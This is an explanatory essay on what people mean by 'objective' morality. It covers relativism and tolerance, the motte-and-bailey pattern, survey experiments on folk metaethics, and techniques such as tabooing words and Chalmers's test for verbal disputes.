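Many people are drawn to relativism because it seems respectful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the argument that it promotes tolerance by encouraging us to understand other cultures on their own terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism treats the claim that we should tolerate those we disagree with as a separate, normative position. To get there from relativism, people argue roughly as follows:

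1. No moral code is objectively correct.
2. If no code is objectively correct, nobody may impose their own code on others.
3. So we must tolerate other codes.

According to the first premise, no single standard is correct for everyone. The second premise sounds right because "we can't impose our morality on them" has two meanings. It can mean that our code isn't correct for them, which relativists believe, or that it would be wrong for us to interfere. If it is wrong for anyone to interfere, whatever their code, then one standard is correct for everyone and the first premise is false.

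If the duty of tolerance instead belongs only to *our* code, the contradiction disappears, but the duty no longer applies to anyone whose code lacks it, such as the members of Kagan's society, which requires them to kill outsiders.

The argument works better with an openly stated value. Many people think it is wrong to coerce others without a justification that those others could reasonably accept. If no single standard is correct for everyone, such a justification will often be unavailable, so people who hold this value should often leave other societies alone. But the value doesn't protect every moral code. In a slave society, the masters owe the slaves a justification too, and an outsider who respects only the masters' point of view is siding with them. Universalists can also defend tolerance, either because the standard that is correct for everyone includes it or because they may be wrong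 about what that standard requires.

### "Consequences are measurable, so everyone must accept this morality"

A reader impressed by Harris's comparison of morality with medicine might reason like this:

1. Scientists can measure how much suffering an act causes.
2. So it is an objective fact that some acts are wrong.
3. Everyone must accept objective facts.
4. So everyone must accept a morality that aims to minimise suffering.

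The first line is plausible on the consequence reading, at least for acts with large effects. The second follows only if causing suffering is what makes acts wrong, which is the value premise that Harris's critics asked him to defend. The third is reasonable if accepting a fact means believing it when the evidence is good. But accepting a morality means living by it, and the conclusion that everyone must live by the same one requires both the universal and the reason-giving readings.

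The planter and the councillor who puts the worst-off group first can both accept the measurements and reject the morality.

A defender could add the premise that everyone has a reason to prevent suffering, regardless of what they want. Nagel believes something like this, and if it is true, measurements can help people find out which acts they have reason to avoid. But no measurement supports the premise, and without it the conclusion has no authority over the planter. The councillors would also still have to argue about how to weigh one person's suffering against another's.

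A conclusion about only those people who *want* there to be less suffering is easier to defend. It doesn't apply to the planter, but it applies to most people, and doctors rely on the same kind of argument when they advise patients who want to get well. Defending the original conclusion requires the first repair, and most of the argument will probably be about the added premise.

### The motte and the bailey

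A speaker can also switch meanings over the course of a conversation. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named one such pattern after the medieval motte-and-bailey castle. The bailey was pleasant land behind a ditch, which its owners could not hold against a serious attack. When one came, the owners withdrew to the motte, a dark and damp stone tower on a mound, until it was safe to come out. In an argument, the bailey is the strong claim that a speaker wants people to believe, and the motte is a weaker claim that is much easier to defend.

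One of Shackel's examples is the statement that morality is socially constructed. It sounds like radical relativism until the speaker explains that "morality" means people's *beliefs* about right and wrong. Society obviously influences those beliefs, since people acquire many of them through language.

Believers in objective morality can use the same tactic. Someone may say that slavery is wrong whatever anyone thinks and that every slaveholder has a reason to stop. When a critic asks for an argument, the speaker claims to have meant only that slavery isn't a matter of taste. Once the critic agrees, the speaker goes back to saying that every slaveholder has a reason to stop. A sceptic may likewise say that no society's practices are really wrong, claim only that moral beliefs are products of human brains when questioned, and then repeat the original statement. A realist can accept the claim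 about brains, since beliefs about arithmetic are products of human brains too.

Shackel objects to calling the pattern itself a fallacy, because a fallacy is a bad argument and a doctrine is a collection of claims. Shackel also objects to calling it an equivocation, because a speaker can retreat by asserting something else, without changing the meaning of any word. The fallacy occurs when someone offers arguments for the weak claim as if they supported the strong one, which Shackel calls "Motte, therefore Bailey".

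The distinction matters when different people make the two claims. In that case no individual has argued badly, but Shackel thinks it is still fair to criticise adherents of a doctrine who advance the strong claim by relying on other adherents' defence of the weak one. This is reasonable if they do rely on that defence. But philosophers who share the label "realist" often hold different views, and Sayre-McCord has no duty to defend Parfit's. The accusation is also unfair to someone who would be satisfied if everyone accepted only the weak claim.

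Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) calls the pattern the mirror image of attacking an opponent's least representative allies. People who know about both tricks can accuse each other indefinitely. The defender complains that the critic chose the silliest version of the view, and the critic complains that the defender chose the safest. Both may be right if nobody has said which claim they are debating.

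### One position in two debates

A person can also give opposite answers to the same question without changing their position. In *Are there objective values?*, Alonzo Fyfe recalls being in two online debates at the same time about whether there are objective moral values. Fyfe argued in one that there are and in the other that there are none, while defending exactly the same view in both.

On that view, all value depends on desires. Someone with an aversion to pain has a reason to keep their hand off a hot stove and a reason to discourage other people from forcing it onto one. They can do this with rewards and threats, or with praise and condemnation, which can change what other people want. Fyfe calls an act wrong if people generally have reasons to discourage acts of that kind in these ways.

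The first debate was about whether acts have an intrinsic moral property that requires us to do or avoid them. Fyfe agreed with Mackie that they don't. The second was about whether there are moral facts that don't depend on an individual's or a culture's attitudes towards those facts. Fyfe said there are, because people had reasons to condemn promise-breakers before Fyfe was born and would have them even if nobody noticed. According to Fyfe, Mackie saw the distinction too. Mackie granted that whether something satisfies a desire can be an objective matter, but he did not count that as an objective value.

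Fyfe's view stayed the same and only the question changed, so this wasn't a retreat to a weaker claim. In a third debate using Enoch's definition, which excludes dependence on the desires of anyone involved, Fyfe would probably have had to answer no again.

Fyfe thinks people who miss the ambiguity make one of two mistakes. Some notice that there are no intrinsic commands, and infer that moral claims are merely claims about attitudes. Others notice that approval could not make slavery right, and infer that there must be intrinsic commands. Neither inference is valid, because a moral fact could depend on what people want without depending on whether they approve of the act.

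## Which of these do ordinary people mean?

Philosophers have usually assumed that people without philosophical training treat moral claims as objective, a hypothesis called folk objectivism. Mackie relied on a version of it when he said that people making ordinary moral judgements claim to point to something objectively prescriptive. For a long time, hardly anyone tested the hypothesis.

### Robbing a bank and wearing pyjamas

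In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) looked at how people respond to someone who disagrees with them. They avoided asking people outright whether morality is objective because they thought the question was so ambiguous that they wouldn't know what the answers meant.

In their first experiment, 50 Princeton undergraduates rated their agreement with 26 statements on a scale from 1 to 6, and marked each statement as true, false, or an opinion or attitude. One of the moral statements was that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is a morally bad action. Other statements were about facts (Boston is further north than Los Angeles), conventions (wearing pyjamas to a seminar is wrong behaviour) or taste (Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton). For each student, the experimenters then chose five statements on which the student had a strong view, two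 of them moral, and told the student that somebody else had disagreed. The student could reply that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was, or that the student might be mistaken.

Goodwin and Darley combined the two answers into a score. Students scored 3 if they called a statement true (or false) and thought somebody had to be mistaken, and 1 if they called it an opinion and thought nobody had to be. Mixed answers scored 2. The averages were 2.91 for facts, 2.56 for moral statements, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for taste. In the second experiment, with 71 undergraduates and five seminary students, they replaced the first question with "can there be a correct answer as to whether this statement is true?" Moral statements then averaged 2.60 and facts 2.70, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

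These averages, which make people look like objectivists, come only from statements the students felt strongly about. The answers to the first question, which covered every statement, varied widely between moral issues.

| Moral statement about | Average agreement, first experiment (1 to 6) | Called it true, first experiment | Said there can be a correct answer, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
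| Racial discrimination | 5.86 | 54% | 79% |
| Robbing a bank | 5.77 | 61% | 83% |
| Cheating on a lifeguard exam | 5.72 | 58% | 83% |
| Giving anonymously to charity | 5.42 | 36% | 51% |
| Stem cell research | 4.58 | 2% | 24% |
| Assisted death | 4.36 | 8% | 17% |
| Abortion | 4.12 | 2% | 22% |

Only 13 of the 50 students in the first experiment, and 9 of the 76 participants in the second, gave the same kind of answer about all eight moral statements. Many psychologists have concluded that most people are pluralists, who treat some moral questions as objective and others as relative.

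It isn't clear what the students meant by "true", though. In the first experiment, 86% of them called a statement about driving on the left true, while 68% called it true that opening fire on a crowd is bad. Traffic rules hold only because people have adopted them, so many of the students can't have been using "true" to mean true regardless of what anyone thinks. They also hardly ever said that they might be the mistaken one; only one of the 157 answers about morality that scored 3 in the two experiments took that form. This is understandable when the subject is bank robbery, but it suggests that the question partly measures confidence. Goodwin and Darley point out that it can't measure only confidence, because the students also felt strongly about matters of taste but didn't treat those as objective.

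### Classmates, Mamilons and Pentars

Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), suspected that the answers depend on whom people imagine disagreeing. Joshua Knobe, one of the researchers, describes the design in an essay for the National Humanities Center. Participants read about Horace, a man who finds his youngest child extremely unattractive and therefore kills him. They were told that one of their classmates thought the killing was morally wrong and that another individual thought it was permissible. In one condition that individual was Sam, an ordinary man who enjoys college football. In another it was a member of the Mamilons, an invented Amazonian tribe with its own values and coming-of-age rituals. In the third it was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship, love or happiness, whose only goal is to fill the universe with equilateral pentagons.

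Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. The average was above 5 for Sam, close to the midpoint for the Mamilon, and well into the relativist half of the scale for the Pentar. So people who look like objectivists when asked about their neighbours may give relativist answers about extraterrestrials.

Knobe's explanation is that people become more relativist as they engage with other perspectives. His analogy is the claim that a day has twenty-four hours, which seems objectively true until you think about planets that rotate more slowly. The explanation fits some earlier findings, for instance that people more open to experience give more relativist answers. It also fits Goodwin and Darley's finding that people who solved puzzles requiring them to consider several possibilities gave more relativist answers than those who failed.

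A commenter on the essay noticed that the participants can't have been what Tilley calls agent relativists. If the code of Horace's own culture decided the matter, either the classmate or the Pentar would have to be wrong. Another commenter, Kevin DeLapp, worried that people answer playfully when asked about pentagon-builders, and that they may only have been hesitant to give reasons to such an exotic culture.

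Sousa, Allard and colleagues raised a more damaging objection to the earlier study ten years later, in *Folk moral objectivism* (2021). Participants seem to assume that people from distant cultures don't fully understand the act in question. Someone who excuses the Pentar may therefore think that the Pentar has failed to grasp what Horace did, not that killing the child is permissible by Pentar standards. Sousa, Allard and colleagues defend the view that people are objectivists about harmful acts they consider unjust, and think that only the person who condemns such an act is right. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, in *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2025), find their objection to the earlier study convincing.

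### What the standard question detects

Most of these experiments ask some version of "if two people disagree about a moral question, must at least one of them be mistaken?" Suppose they disagree about whether slavery is wrong, and each agrees with most of their own society. The table shows how people with various views should answer if they understand the question.

| What the person answering believes | The two belong to one society | The two belong to different societies |
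|---|---|---|
| One standard is correct for everyone, whatever anyone thinks. | Yes | Yes |
| One standard is correct for everyone because God commands it. | Yes | Yes |
| Each society's code makes moral claims true for its members. | Yes | No |
| Each individual's attitudes make moral claims true for that individual. | No | No |
| Moral claims aim at the truth but are never true. | Yes, both are mistaken. | Yes, both are mistaken. |
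| Moral claims only voice attitudes. | No | No |

(In the first column the two can't both agree with most of their society, so suppose that one of them dissents.)

When the disputants share a society, a "yes" shows little except that the person isn't a subjectivist or an expressivist. The cross-cultural version can also identify people who accept the group-relative reading. Neither version separates the universal reading from the stance-independent one, since someone who believes in divine commands and someone who believes in truths that depend on nobody's commands give the same answers. Goodwin and Darley said they were interested in whether moral truth is independent of minds, and they knew that this differs from whether a standard applies to everyone, but their question doesn't distinguish the two.

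The question also doesn't show whether people hold the consequence or reason-giving readings. People who think wrongness is a matter of suffering will answer that somebody is mistaken, but they will mean mistaken about suffering. Kant and Foot in 1972 could both answer "yes" while disagreeing about whether an indifferent slaveholder has any reason to stop. And people who have nothing definite in mind can still choose an answer.

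These distinctions affect the results. *Folk Moral Objectivism and Its Measurement* treats belief in "independent truth" and belief in "universal truth" as separate variables. On a measure of willingness to harm, people who believed more strongly in universal truth were more punitive towards those who violate norms, while people who believed more strongly in independent truth were less punitive. A single score for "objectivism" would combine two beliefs that have opposite relationships with punitiveness.

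### How participants understood the question

Even a well-designed question fails if people misunderstand it. Goodwin and Darley had asked participants to explain each disagreement, and excluded only 7 of 102 answers because the participant had imagined some other source for it, such as a misread question. But when Bush and Moss reviewed 100 of the same explanations in *Misunderstanding Metaethics* (2020), they judged that 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes, 44% attributed it to something else, and 15% were unclear. One participant supposed that anyone who approved of robbing a bank must have been thinking of extreme circumstances.

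Some of the unclear answers may have come from people who understood the question. "Education, cultural background, financial situation" explains why people's values differ, and it would be a natural answer from someone who took the difference in values for granted. But even if all the unclear answers are counted as correct, over two fifths of the explanations were still incorrect.

Better evidence comes from questions that have nothing to do with morality. James Beebe asked people about a disagreement over whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday. Only one side can be right, yet 45% of Americans said that both could be correct. In later studies, 53% of participants in China, 48% in Poland and 53% in Ecuador said the same. Only 8% of Americans said so about whether New York City is further north than Los Angeles. It is hard to believe that half of these people think the truth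 about ancient history is relative. Bush and Moss suggest that many of them took "both could be correct" to mean that either side might be correct, since nobody knows which one is.

The same misunderstanding could explain why people give relativist answers about abortion and objectivist ones about bank robbery. They may feel less certain about abortion. Experiments in *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020) support a rival explanation, that people treat consensus as evidence that a claim is universally true. This would be a reasonable inference about a real metaethical question. In the last experiment, people who rejected universal truth still regarded highly unusual moral positions as mistaken, which resembles the group-relative reading more than subjectivism. Both explanations may be right about different participants.

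Using the word "objective" in the question doesn't help. In one set of experiments, researchers asked people to rate from 1 to 7 whether there was an "objectively true answer" to a moral question. Bush and Moss asked 57 American adults, recruited online, to explain in their own words what it means to say that moral truth is objective. Bush judged that three meant it was independent of minds, and Moss judged that none did. About 40% gave an explanation closer to the opposite. One wrote, "Moral truth is objective because everyone has different views on what is moral." Others said it meant judging without bias.

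The sample was small and the coding was strict. Bush at first accepted "it means it's a fact, not an opinion" as a correct answer, but came to doubt that it was, because relativists believe in moral facts too. People can also use a word competently without being able to define it. Still, if someone explains "objective" as "varying from person to person", we can't take their rating of how objective a moral question is at face value.

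### Pölzler and Wright's redesigned tasks

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to fix these problems with a survey that first explained the difference between moral judgements and claims about the nature of morality, and tested whether participants had understood it. They also offered answers for views that earlier studies had left out, including error theory and non-cognitivism. When a participant said that one of two disputants from the same culture was right, the next question placed the disputants in different cultures. If the answer stayed the same, a third question was about a case where God had given them different commands.

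Researchers surveyed 172 people, partly online and partly at the College of Charleston, and excluded 55 for problems such as failing attention checks, rushing or copying explanations from the internet. The remaining 117 gave anti-realist answers 77% of the time when the task was about morality in general and 89% of the time when it was about particular claims, such as that men who violently punish their children are cruel. Half of the participants gave anti-realist answers almost every time, and none consistently gave realist ones.

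The cross-cultural question partly explains the contrast with earlier studies. When Pölzler and Wright reclassified as realists everyone who said that one of two people from the same culture must be right, the share of realist answers about particular claims rose from 11% to 40%. Earlier experimenters had therefore probably counted many cultural relativists as objectivists.

The figures for realism may even overstate support for the stance-independent reading, because they include belief in God's commands. Without it, realism made up 13% of the answers about morality in general and 8% of those about particular claims.

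On the other hand, most of the tasks offered four anti-realist answers and only two realist ones, so careless participants would have tended to pick anti-realist answers. The list of particular claims also left out murder and rape, on which people are most likely to be objectivists. The instructions were also hard, and only 35% of the students classified all the practice sentences correctly at the first attempt, although most of the others corrected their mistakes.

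The kind of anti-realism people favoured depended heavily on the task. The same 117 people gave these answers about morality in general.

| Task | Realism, with or without God | Truth depends on the culture | Truth depends on the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best theory of moral claims | 32% | 27% | 7% |
| Say what morality is most like | 21% | 46% | 28% |
| Choose a metaphor for moral facts | 24% | 53% | 19% |
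| Interpret a disagreement | 14% | 19% | 47% |

Pölzler and Wright conclude that many people think moral truth depends both on their own beliefs and on those of their culture. They call this anti-realist pluralism, and some participants described their views this way. But although almost nobody chose the theory that moral facts depend on the individual, nearly half then interpreted a disagreement as though that theory were true. People with a settled view, even a complicated one, should have answered more consistently.

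### Perhaps there is no answer

Lance Bush thinks ordinary speakers may have no determinate view for an experiment to discover. Bush calls this "the indeterminacy of folk metaethics" in the subtitle of a 2023 dissertation, *Schrödinger's Categories*. In the Greenberg and Bush interview, Bush credits the philosopher Michael Gill with the idea that people sometimes use moral language as realists would, sometimes as anti-realists would, and sometimes without being committed to either.

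Knobe's example of the twenty-four-hour day shows how this could be. Someone who says that a day has twenty-four hours, and has never thought about other planets, hasn't claimed that this is true everywhere or that it is true only on Earth. If an experimenter brings up Mars, they will work out an answer, but it would be a mistake to report that answer as what they meant all along. Likewise, a parent who tells a child that hitting is wrong doesn't need an opinion about whether it would be wrong if everyone approved.

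Bush also complains that philosophers study "toy" sentences. "Murder is wrong", printed in an article, is a description of something people might say, and nobody is using it to warn, blame or persuade anyone. Someone studying violence would want to observe actual fights. The sentences in the experiments have the same fault, because participants read them on a screen and not during a quarrel.

Pölzler and Wright reply that their participants paid attention, mostly understood the subject, gave explanations that roughly matched their answers, and were consistently anti-realist more often than chance would predict. This is good evidence that the participants had views by the end of the survey, which took 45 minutes on average, but weaker evidence that they had them at the beginning. Pölzler and Wright allow that people may form determinate intuitions about objectivity only by reflecting and being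 taught. Bush and Moss had the same worry about training people, which changes the question from what they think to what they would think after some philosophy.

Knobe takes a position in between. In a reply to comments on his National Humanities Center essay, he says that people seem to be drawn to objectivism and relativism at once, and that he feels this himself. On this view people have two conflicting inclinations, whereas on Bush's view they may have none until somebody asks. A questionnaire could hardly distinguish the two views, because both predict answers that shift with the wording. David Moss has argued that surveys can't detect some plausible metaethical positions, and recommends interviews, in which a researcher can at least ask what a person meant.

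### Answers that please other people

People's answers might also be a way of managing relationships. Moss and colleagues propose that people say "you can both be right" to signal that they tolerate disagreement, and say that one side must be wrong to signal that they don't. This would explain why people are more objectivist about matters nearly everyone agrees on, since taking a firm stance there impresses many allies and offends few opponents.

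In the first of five studies, 210 Americans read a survey answer supposedly written by a man called John. In about half the cases, John said that when people disagree about a moral issue, at most one answer can be correct. In the rest, he said that each person can be correct by their own moral standards. Participants thought the relativist John was more tolerant and empathic, had a better character, and would make better company. The second study replicated these results and also found that objectivists seem more serious about morality.

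The advantage of being a relativist depended on the issue and on whether John agreed with the participant about it. In the fourth study, the researchers asked participants to try to make a good impression on someone who agreed or disagreed with them, and the participants changed their answers accordingly. So people have some idea which answer each kind of person would prefer.

The first four studies show why people might adjust their answers for the sake of their reputation. The fifth comes closest to testing whether they do, and it found no sign of it. Participants' answers did not change when the researchers told them that a person who agreed or disagreed with them would evaluate them, without asking them to make a good impression. Moss and colleagues say that either the participants weren't worried about their reputation or reputation has less influence on these judgements than on how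 people evaluate one another.

### Does moral talk presuppose objectivity?

Many realists would say that questionnaires are the wrong place to look. What matters to them is how people argue when they are absorbed in a moral question and not commenting on it. The philosopher David Brink said that his appeal to common-sense moral thinking was not a prediction about a Gallup poll. Björnsson, in *Do 'objectivist' features of moral discourse and thinking support moral objectivism?*, sets out the argument that realists build on this behaviour:

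1. In moral disagreements, people normally reason and behave as if objectivism were correct.
2. Objectivism offers a simpler explanation of this than relativism, error theory or non-cognitivism does.
3. So there is considerable evidence for objectivism.

He uses "objectivism" to mean that moral thoughts can be true, that some things really are right or wrong, and that in most typical moral disagreements one party is right, and not just from some point of view. This is close to the universal reading and allows for theories on which moral truth depends on an ideal observer.

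Björnsson grants that people act as if there were objective moral facts. When somebody says that eating meat is wrong, we think about animals, not the speaker. We don't ask "wrong for whom?" in the way we might ask "to the right of what?" when told that something is to the right. If we have good reasons for our own view, we take them as reasons to think the other person is mistaken. People behave the same way about chemistry and arithmetic, where there are objective facts, but not about what is tasty. It is natural to infer that they are responding to objective facts in ethics too, and rival theories seem to need a special explanation of why people act as if there were such facts.

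He attacks the second step by asking how people come to behave like objectivists about the right subjects. They can notice whether they share basic criteria for using a word. If someone calls a married man a bachelor, we conclude that they are using the word oddly. Similarly, mathematicians who start from different axioms stop contradicting each other and say which system they mean. People can also keep track of the same thing in the world, as they do with water.

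Neither shared criteria nor a common property seems to give people a single subject in ethics. People share some criteria, for example that an act must be under a person's control to be wrong. But they disagree about what sort of control is needed, whom morality protects, how much we owe to strangers and when a lie is harmless. If people were sensitive to such differences, they should by now suspect that they are talking about different things, as the mathematicians do. A single property that everyone is tracking is just as hard to find. Yet utilitarians and libertarians still argue as though they had the same subject. Either something else explains their behaviour in ethics, or the usual mechanisms are too imprecise to show whether a subject is objective. Both possibilities undermine the inference from how people argue to objective moral facts.

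Objectivists can repeat that people are biased or haven't reflected enough, and add that everyone shares some very abstract criterion. Björnsson accepts that this may be so. But nobody has shown, without building contested moral assumptions into the description of reflection, that people would converge. Objectivists who appeal to convergence are also giving a special explanation of moral talk, and needing one was supposed to be a disadvantage of rival theories.

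The argument removes a popular reason for believing objectivism, but it doesn't show that objectivism is false, and Björnsson doesn't say that it does. Objectivists could restore the reason by explaining in detail how people with such different criteria come to be talking about the same thing.

### Why it matters what people mean

None of this shows whether there are objective moral truths. Whether everyone believes in them or doubts them, everyone could be wrong. On the stance-independent reading, this follows from the definition.

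Popular belief might still affect which side has the burden of proof, since some realists presume that morality is as objective as it seems to ordinary people. Pölzler and Wright think their results reverse this presumption, so that realists must now argue for their view first. That goes too far if the training or the choice of options partly determined participants' answers. The safer conclusion is that nobody can take the presumption for granted, because the evidence that morality seems objective to most people is poor.

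How people use moral words matters more directly to theories about what those words mean. If ordinary speakers don't make the claim that Mackie attributed to them, he accused them of an error they didn't commit. A relativist who says that "wrong" means "forbidden by my society's code" is also making a claim about speakers, and so is an expressivist. Bush finds it puzzling that philosophers make such claims about ordinary people without checking. But these experiments leave Mackie's own claim largely untested, because the question "must one of them be mistaken?" isn't about demands that bind people regardless of what they want.

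As a commenter told Knobe, an average also can't settle what a word means when the participants disagree so much. Some philosophers aren't trying to describe how people use moral words. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bush, compares this to the difference between studying the word "dog" and studying dogs. If moral words work as Boyd thinks, people could be as confused about what "good" refers to as they once were about what water is made of.

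### What professional philosophers say

Philosophers know the distinctions that the participants in these experiments lacked, so a survey of philosophers should be easier to interpret. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers put 30 questions to 931 philosophers from 99 departments, as they describe in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). Björnsson reports that a majority accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and that graduate students in philosophy answered similarly. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers extended the list to 100 questions and surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world.

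The question in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* is "Meta-ethics: moral anti-realism or moral realism?", which doesn't mention objectivity. Philosophers often take realism to imply objectivity, but a definition that *Beyond minimalism* describes as influential doesn't require it, and neither does Sayre-McCord's. A philosopher who accepts such a definition could be a relativist and still choose "realism", and one who follows Railton could choose it while denying that everyone has a reason to be moral.

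Another question in the survey does use the word "objective", asking whether the meaning of life is subjective, objective or nonexistent. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 33% accepted or leaned towards "subjective", 32% towards "objective" and 16% towards "nonexistent", while 29% gave some other answer. Even professionals seem reluctant to choose between options with so little explanation.

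## How can two people find out which meaning they are using?

Two people in conversation can ask each other what they mean, which researchers can't do once a survey is over. The two people can start by agreeing not to say "objective".

### Banning the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008) borrows a method from the party game Taboo, in which a player has to get a partner to guess a word such as "baseball" without saying it or giveaways such as "bat" and "pitch". Yudkowsky applies the rule to an old puzzle. One person says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and another says that it doesn't. If neither may use the word "sound", the first has to say that the tree causes acoustic vibrations, and the second that it causes no auditory experiences. Both statements can be true, so the two people no longer disagree.

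Banning the word "objective" can also reveal a disagreement that the word hides. Craig and Harris both say that morality is objective. Without that word, Craig would have to talk about God, and Harris about the well-being of conscious creatures.

The ban has to cover close synonyms and any new word invented with the same meaning. When the subject is free will, Yudkowsky also rules out "choose", "decide" and "responsible". People discussing whether slavery is objectively wrong should also give up "absolutely", "intrinsically" and "it's just a fact". They can keep "wrong" if they agree that slavery is wrong and differ only about what sort of truth that is.

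Yudkowsky thinks it is better to avoid a troublesome word than to define it. Many people would readily define "objective" as "mind-independent", for example, but this leaves it unclear whether the wrong of causing pain could be objective, since pain depends on a mind. It is harder to be vague when you have to drop the word and say whether slavery would still be wrong if everybody approved of it.

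### Is the dispute only about a word?

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, turns a ban of this kind into a test. He begins with William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Bystanders who agree about how the man and the squirrel moved can disagree only about what the phrase means. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what some expression means.

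His method of elimination has three steps:

1. Ban the word.
2. Look for a sentence, in the vocabulary that remains, about which the two people still disagree. This disagreement must not itself be verbal, and it must be part of the original one.
3. If they find such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was verbal, with one exception.

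Roughly, the new disagreement is part of the old one if settling it would settle the old one. If the two people agreed that the new sentence was true, they would also agree that the old one was true, and if they agreed that the new one was false, they would agree that the old one was false. This requirement keeps them from changing the subject. Two people who disagree about whether slavery is objectively wrong may also disagree about whether God exists, but that is part of their dispute only if agreeing about God would lead them to agree about slavery.

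If one of them thinks slavery would be wrong even if every human being approved of it, and the other thinks it wouldn't be, they have a real dispute. Two people who agree about that, and about every other sentence they try, are arguing only about a word. Chalmers points out that whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people having it as well as on the sentence they dispute. So nobody can say in general that the debate about objective moral truth is verbal.

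The exception is what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it might leave people unable to state a real disagreement. So failing to restate a claim doesn't prove that the claim is empty. He thinks such cases are rare in English and involve only words for especially primitive concepts. "Objective" is unlikely to be such a word, since people can restate claims about objectivity in several ways, but "wrong" and "reason" are more likely candidates.

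### Numbering the senses

Once two people have found different restatements, they can number them, which Chalmers calls the subscript gambit. If one person says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices, they can call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. They may then find that they disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, which is a clearer question than what freedom "really" is.

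Muehlhauser does this for "objective" in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*. He distinguishes three senses by what the facts that make moral claims true or false must not depend on:

- Moral facts are **objective₁** if they rest on facts that do not depend on minds.
- They are **objective₂** if they rest on facts that do not depend on the opinions of any sentient being.
- They are **objective₃** if they rest on facts that do not depend on the opinions of humans.

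The first three rows of the table follow his discussion, and the last applies his definitions to the group-relative reading.

| What makes an act right | Objective₁? | Objective₂? | Objective₃? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It maximises the well-being of conscious creatures (Harris). | No | Yes | Yes |
| A just and loving God approves of it (Craig, as Muehlhauser presents him). | No | No | Yes |
| It accords with the preferences of Washoe, a chimpanzee. | No | No | Yes |
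| The society's code permits it. | No | No | No |

Well-being is a state of mind, so Harris's theory is not objective₁. But an act either increases well-being or it doesn't, whatever anyone thinks of the act, so the theory is objective₂ and objective₃. Someone who asks whether Harris thinks morality is objective needs to say which sense they mean.

Muehlhauser finds Craig using "objective" on a single page to mean both independent of people's opinions and independent of human opinions. Since Craig's God is a person, Muehlhauser assumes he must mean independent of human opinions, which is the third sense. But a chimpanzee's preferences could also make morality objective in that sense, and Muehlhauser doubts that audiences would be impressed to learn this. A theist who grounds values in God's nature, not his opinions, could still say that those values are objective₂. In a note, Muehlhauser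 suggests that Craig may have had a fourth sense in mind, independence from the opinions of anyone except God. But Harris's theory is objective in that sense too, so using that sense doesn't help Craig show that only God could make morality objective.

All of these senses are versions of the stance-independent reading, but they differ in whose stance must not matter. A person could know that a theory is objective₂ without knowing whether it gives an indifferent slaveholder a reason to stop.

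### Four questions

Many people can't restate a claim when asked, but they can say what they think about a case. Each of these questions helps separate one meaning from another.

| Question | Answer that points to one reading | Answer that points to another |
|---|---|---|
| Would slavery still be wrong if everyone approved of it? | "Yes": stance-independent | "No": group-relative, or a view on which individual attitudes decide |
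| Is slavery wrong for people in a society whose code permits it? | "Yes": universal | "No": group-relative |
| What observation would change your mind? | "Proof that it doesn't lower anyone's well-being": consequence | "None, but an argument might": some other reading. "Nothing could": perhaps the undefined use |
| Does a slaveholder who doesn't care have a reason to stop? | "Yes, whatever he wants": reason-giving | "Only if stopping would serve something he wants": some other reading |

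The answers often need a follow-up. People who believe in divine commands will say "yes" to the first question, so the next question is whether slavery would be right if God approved of it. If they say God never would, one can ask whether that is because slavery is already wrong.

A "yes" to the second question may mean only "yes, by my standards", so it helps to ask whether a member of the other society who calls slavery permissible is saying something false. If the person replies that both sides could be right, the questioner should check whether they mean "either could be, and I don't know which", as many participants in experiments apparently did.

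The third question is what would change the speaker's verdict on slavery. Some people would call slavery wrong even if every slave were content, because they think nobody may own another person. They may care a great deal about suffering, but the consequence reading doesn't cover everything they mean.

People often answer the last question by saying that the slaveholder would never listen, but that is about his motivation, not about what he has reason to do. All four questions are worth asking because one reading rarely implies another.

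### Enoch's three tests

Enoch's *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)* offers three tests that rely on how people react to ordinary cases.

The first is the spinach test, which starts from a joke Enoch borrows from Korsgaard. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. This is funny because the child's only reason not to eat spinach would disappear if he liked it. Enoch's next case is a woman who is glad she wasn't born in the Middle Ages, because she would have believed that the earth is at the centre of the universe, which is false. Her remark isn't funny, because the earth's position doesn't depend on her beliefs. The last case is an American who is glad he grew up in the late twentieth century, because in the eighteenth he would have accepted slavery and racism, and they are wrong. Enoch finds this as sensible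 as the remark about astronomy.

The test detects the stance-independent reading. If a person's own attitude or the local code made slavery right or wrong, the American's remark would be as silly as the child's. But the remark would also not be silly coming from someone who believes that God forbids slavery in every century, or from an appraiser relativist who judges the eighteenth century by today's code.

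The second test is about what a disagreement feels like to the people having it. People arguing about whether bitter chocolate is better than milk chocolate seem to be stating preferences, while people arguing about whether human actions affect global warming seem to be looking for a fact that doesn't depend on them. Enoch reports that arguing about abortion feels to him exactly like arguing about global warming, and he predicts that his readers will feel the same. He says that deliberating alone is similar. Someone wondering whether an abortion would be wrong doesn't seem to be asking what they would like, as someone choosing chocolate would be.

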